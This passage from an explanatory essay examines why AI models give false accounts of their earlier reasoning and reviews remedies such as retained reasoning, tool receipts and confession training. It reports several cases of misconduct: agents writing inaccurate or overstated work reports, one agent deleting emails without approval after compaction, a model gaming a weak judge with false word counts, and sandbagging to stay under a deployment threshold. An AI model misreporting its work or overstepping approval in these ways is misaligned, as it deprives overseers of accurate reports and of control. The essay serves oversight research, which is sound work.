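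(*b* − *c*) / *n* = 40 / 200 = 0.20

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √62 / 200 ≈ 0.039.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 28 points, assuming the conversations are independent. If many of them used the same question, the researcher would need to account for that, and the interval would probably be wider.

If the controls worked, this would be strong evidence that the missing reasoning caused some of the false accounts. Restoring it prevented a net 20 of every 50, or 40%, but this doesn't show which 40 of the 100 false accounts had this cause. Two identical copies would sometimes disagree by chance, and chance alone may explain the 15 conversations where only the retained copy produced a false account.

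The remaining 30% show that a model can give false accounts even when its reasoning has not been dropped. They count as concealment, whether the model planned to mislead, followed a rule against disclosure or overlooked the relevant line. Reading its new hidden reasoning and varying the instructions could help separate these causes.

The other causes of false accounts in the retained copy also may not account for 30 of the 50 points in the dropped copy. For example, a rule against disclosing reasoning might cause 10 of the 30 points in the retained copy but have no effect when there is no reasoning to protect. Without that rule, restoring the reasoning would reduce false accounts from 50% to 20%, a benefit of 30 points instead of 20.

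The other copies could narrow down the explanation. If 32% of accounts were false when the model had a summary, it would seem to need only the main facts of its earlier reasoning. If 60% of accounts in the swapped copy named the inserted method, that would be good evidence that the model was reading the text. And if the notice about removed reasoning cut false accounts from 50% to 25%, with a matching rise in admitted gaps, it would have prevented half of the false accounts without restoring any reasoning.

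Causes can also reinforce each other. Suppose a leading question raises false accounts from 50% to 70% in the dropped copy, but only from 30% to 35% in the retained copy. The leading question then does 15 points more damage when the reasoning is missing:

(70 − 50) − (35 − 30) = 15.

In that case, blaming only agreement with the user or only dropped reasoning would be misleading, because the model agrees more readily when it has no record that contradicts the user.

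The 20-point benefit would apply to one model and to questions chosen because their methods vary. In ordinary chats, many answers already show their steps or have only one likely method. If a quarter of follow-up questions resembled those in the experiment and retained reasoning made no difference to the rest, the overall benefit would be 0.25 × 20 = 5 percentage points.

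## Ways to get accurate accounts of earlier turns

Developers who want fewer false accounts can keep the earlier reasoning available, give users a record that the model didn't write, or make the model more likely to indicate when information is missing. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from coding agents, because researchers can check an agent's account against its actions.

### Keeping the earlier reasoning

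The most direct remedy is to leave the hidden reasoning in the context. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent can then answer questions about its own work. The agent worked on 37 software bugs in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risks. After each stage, the researchers copied the session and asked the agent factual questions, such as which test scripts it had created and what each one did. They put the same 4,799 questions to a separate reader model, which they gave different parts of the record.

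| Who answered, and from what | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent, with its reasoning carried forward | 93.6% |
| A reader with the full record, reasoning included | 92.7% |
| A reader with everything the terminal displayed | 73.6% |
| A reader with the user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |

The reader with the full record did almost as well as the agent, so the agent seems to have needed the text more than any private memory of the work. The reasoning may not explain the whole 19-point difference between the second and third rows, because the full record contains more than the terminal output and the reasoning. The questions also came from the full record, which favours anyone who can read it. Most of what the reports left out was facts, failures and progress, so the study is better evidence about what an agent did than about why it did it.

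Keeping the hidden reasoning in context doesn't ensure an accurate account if the real reason never appeared in that reasoning, or if the reason is in context and the model conceals it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds examples of the first problem, including choices that nobody could have predicted from the model's reasoning.

#### What retention costs

Old reasoning takes up context space, and the model has to process it again at every turn. If each turn leaves *k* tokens of reasoning, then by turn *n* the context holds

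*k*(*n* − 1)

tokens of old reasoning, and over the whole conversation the model has reread

*k* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2.

If each turn adds 5,000 tokens, the context holds 95,000 tokens from earlier turns by the start of the 20th, and the model rereads 950,000 tokens in total over the 20 turns. Caching makes the rereading cheaper but doesn't free any space in the context. Liu and colleagues note that reasoning can take up most of the context budget in such conversations.

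Dropping the reasoning has a price too. Anthropic warns that it can significantly increase output tokens, presumably because the model works things out again.

A long history can also make the model less accurate. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) kept question difficulty constant and found that accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when the model kept the full conversation. A verified summary of the current state prevented this. The answers' coherence and stability stayed flat or rose as accuracy fell, so these measures did not reveal the decline. Şenol measured how the whole history affects task accuracy and did not test how hidden reasoning affects explanations.

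The third drawback is the risk to privacy. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found that in 3–49% of replies, depending on the model, protected personal information appeared in the hidden reasoning but not in the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely revealed such information in its answers, but 50% of its replies exposed it in either the reasoning or the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), models told to use placeholders such as "<address>" still used at least one real piece of data in 19–78% of cases. If the system keeps that reasoning, a later question or a malicious instruction in a web page has more chances to extract the information.

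If the provider lets developers choose which old reasoning to keep in each request, a program could leave it out of ordinary turns and restore it only for follow-up questions. The program would still have to store the reasoning securely and recognise which messages are follow-up questions.

### Carrying a summary forward

Keeping a summary of the reasoning takes far fewer tokens than keeping all of it. In Baldelli and colleagues' Hangman games, a private note of under 100 tokens usually preserved the secret about as well as the full text. But the researchers knew that the secret would matter later, whereas in ordinary conversations, whoever writes the summary has to guess what the user will ask.

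*KVMem* (2026) expresses the problem with two histories, *H*₁ and *H*₂, and a compaction method *C*:

*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), although *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂.

If a conversation is summarized as "The user asked whether 221 is prime; the answer was no", the summary doesn't show whether the model tested 221 by repeated division or used a difference of squares.

Summaries seem especially likely to lose information about how the work was done. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two, because each summary drew on the previous one. Both results concern users' instructions, but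 models' reasons for past choices may be at similar risk, because an agent can often continue without them.

Sometimes the summary changes the meaning of earlier turns. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. In one session, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails. If the user had asked "Why did you delete those?", the agent could have replied "You asked me to", which would be false even though it matched the agent's only record of the request.

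Wang and colleagues reduced the loss by extracting such instructions separately and attaching them to the summary. This preserved over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary methods. A developer could try the same for reasons by keeping a list of decisions, each with the reason the model gave at the time. Checking the summary before discarding the original would also help. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found that, of the agents it examined, only Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, checks its own summary for lost information.

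It also matters whether the summary is based on the hidden reasoning. When Salle and colleagues removed that reasoning before summarising, GPT-5.4's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while two other models showed no such drop. The test measured task performance rather than the accuracy of later explanations, but a summary written without the reasoning can't include a reason that appeared only there.

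### Stating the method in the answer

The model can also state its method in the visible answer: "No. I tried small primes, and 13 divides it." This adds a few tokens, and the sentence stays in the conversation even if the server drops the reasoning. For factual questions, the model can name the source it used.

Asking for a brief mention may not be enough. When Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of an event to an agent's report, readers became no better at answering questions about it. Adding the supporting evidence raised their scores by 18.9 percentage points over the bare mention. Rewriting the reports with access to the full record, without making them longer, raised scores by about 8 points. In another test, ordinary summaries appended to the original reports let readers recover 3.1% of the details they could not otherwise infer. Summaries aimed at commonly omitted kinds of information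 raised this to 60.2%, but they were more than three times as long.

An agent's account of its method can be false when first written. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of cases, most such claims overstated success. Agents usually write these reports at the end of the work they describe, so dropped reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause.

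Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its final report resembled the plan rather than what it did. This tendency could produce false accounts of method in particular. For example, an agent that planned to compare three options but stopped after one might report comparing all three. Once that claim is in the visible history, the model is likely to rely on it in later turns.

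### Checking claims against a log

The software that runs an agent's tools can record each call and its output in a log that the agent doesn't write. This log is useful because final reports can leave out most actions. In the 5,851 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the reports mentioned about one action in eleven.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a log that a model can't forge. Whenever a tool runs, the software records the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and fingerprints of the input and output in a receipt, which it signs with a key the model never has. If the model cites a call that has no receipt, the call did not happen. On 1,800 test scenarios, some with planted errors, the system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. It caught only 82.3% of inferences presented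 as facts, partly because it relies on the model to label its own inferences. Real errors may be subtler than the planted ones.

A system like this would have exposed o3's claim to have checked a prime number with SymPy, whether or not its reasoning had been kept. But a log has to record which version of the work a test covered. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in two test cases, but it had only run earlier versions that differed from the file it delivered.

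Someone also has to read the log, and a model that does this can accept claims it should reject. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, and it accepted 37 of the 63 that a human reader had rejected. Yang and colleagues had better results with a detector built on GPT-6 Astra that looks for known kinds of false claim. It scored 93.06% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

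### One question with three kinds of record

A log can show that a model ran code, but the model could have run the same code and made the same choice for a different reason. Suppose a user needs software to read a set of files once a night and asks about two fictional programs: "Alder or Birch? Just the name." The model tests both on a sample file, and Alder takes 2.1 seconds while Birch takes 1.4. In its hidden reasoning, the model decides that 0.7 seconds won't matter for a nightly job and picks Birch because its commands are simpler. It replies "Birch". The user then asks, "Why did you choose Birch?"

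| What the model can still see | The most it can truthfully say |
|---|---|
| The reasoning and the tool log | "I tested both. Birch was 0.7 seconds faster, but my reasoning treated that as unimportant and favoured Birch for its simpler commands." |
| The tool log only | "I tested both, and Birch was 0.7 seconds faster. That may be why I chose it, but I can't see my earlier reasoning." |
| Neither | "I can't see how I chose, or whether I tested anything. Simpler commands are a good reason to use Birch, but I don't know whether that was my reason." |

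Even the first answer reports only what the reasoning says, which may not be everything that influenced the choice.

A model with only the log could easily give the false explanation "Because it was faster", which fits every number in the log. A detailed log could therefore make a wrong explanation more convincing, because the user can confirm the times and may assume that the reason is right too.

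With neither record, the model might cite its habits, as in "I usually prefer simpler software." This is weak evidence, since in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct predictions of their own behaviour from a description of the situation had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. Rerunning the original question several times and saving the reasoning would better show what the model usually does, though not what it did this time.

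### Telling the model what is missing

The last two answers require the model to acknowledge that it can't see its earlier reasoning, which it may not do unprompted. A developer could turn the notice from the proposed experiment into a standing instruction: "You cannot see your reasoning from earlier turns. If asked about it, say so, and label any guess as a guess." This takes almost no effort, but no one seems to have measured how much it helps.

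A notice telling the model that its earlier reasoning was removed has to be true for the request that contains it. Including the same notice in every request would be false for a model that still has its reasoning, and could give that model an excuse to withhold a reason it can see. Providers report removals too late to help, so the program has to track what the model will receive next.

Pressing a model for admissions can also produce false ones. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about traits they had received no training to show, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed to four of these traits on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A user should therefore also ask for evidence when a model says it made something up.

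### Training models to confess

In OpenAI's confessions method, a system message prompts the model, after it answers, to report on its answer in a fixed format. The model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A second model scores this confession only for honesty. The score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

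OpenAI tried this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tests designed to get it to cheat, make things up or break instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it did nothing wrong. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations (4.4 / 20).

In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge often accepted this. In its confession, the model admitted that the counts were wrong. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, while the model's rate of confessing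 to them approached 100%.

The confessing model had access to all the reasoning behind its answer, both the written text and the activations, according to *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team. The main results therefore show what training can do when reasoning is retained, but not whether a confessing model would admit that its reasoning was missing.

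Confessions still work when the model answered without hidden reasoning, a finding that is closer to the case of dropped reasoning because the model had no written working to consult. But a model can often check whether it followed an instruction by rereading its answer. It can count the words in a sentence without knowing how it wrote them, whereas rereading "Birch" won't reveal why it chose Birch.

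The follow-up suggests that confessions are less reliable about why a model misbehaved than about what it did. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the developers say they won't deploy a model that scores above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit.

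Confessions were also given to a monitor, a second model that looks for signs of particular behaviour. In many of these tests, the monitor had to judge whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, and it often did worse with the confession than with the hidden reasoning. Confessions helped in some other tests.

Other researchers have tried to make models more honest about themselves without using the same confession format. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a small set of extra weights to report honestly. These weights stay off while the model writes its main answer, so training them can't change how the model produces that answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal computations did so better than other models did, including more capable ones. Such training might correct the account of carrying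 the 1 in 36 + 59, where the relevant activations survive, but it can't recover activations that disappeared with the dropped reasoning.

To extend confessions to follow-up questions, the judge would need evidence that the model lacks. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty wins when the judge is more likely to accept a true confession than a false one. If *h* and *l* are those two probabilities, training favours honesty when

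*h* > *l*.

Like a human rater, a judge that sees only the visible chat can't recognise a false reason for choosing Birch, so *l* may be as high as *h*. A judge that also sees the saved reasoning and a record of the model's context could reject the false reason and accept "I can't see why I chose it". The developer would have to save the reasoning during training, but the model could learn to give that answer without ever getting the reasoning back.
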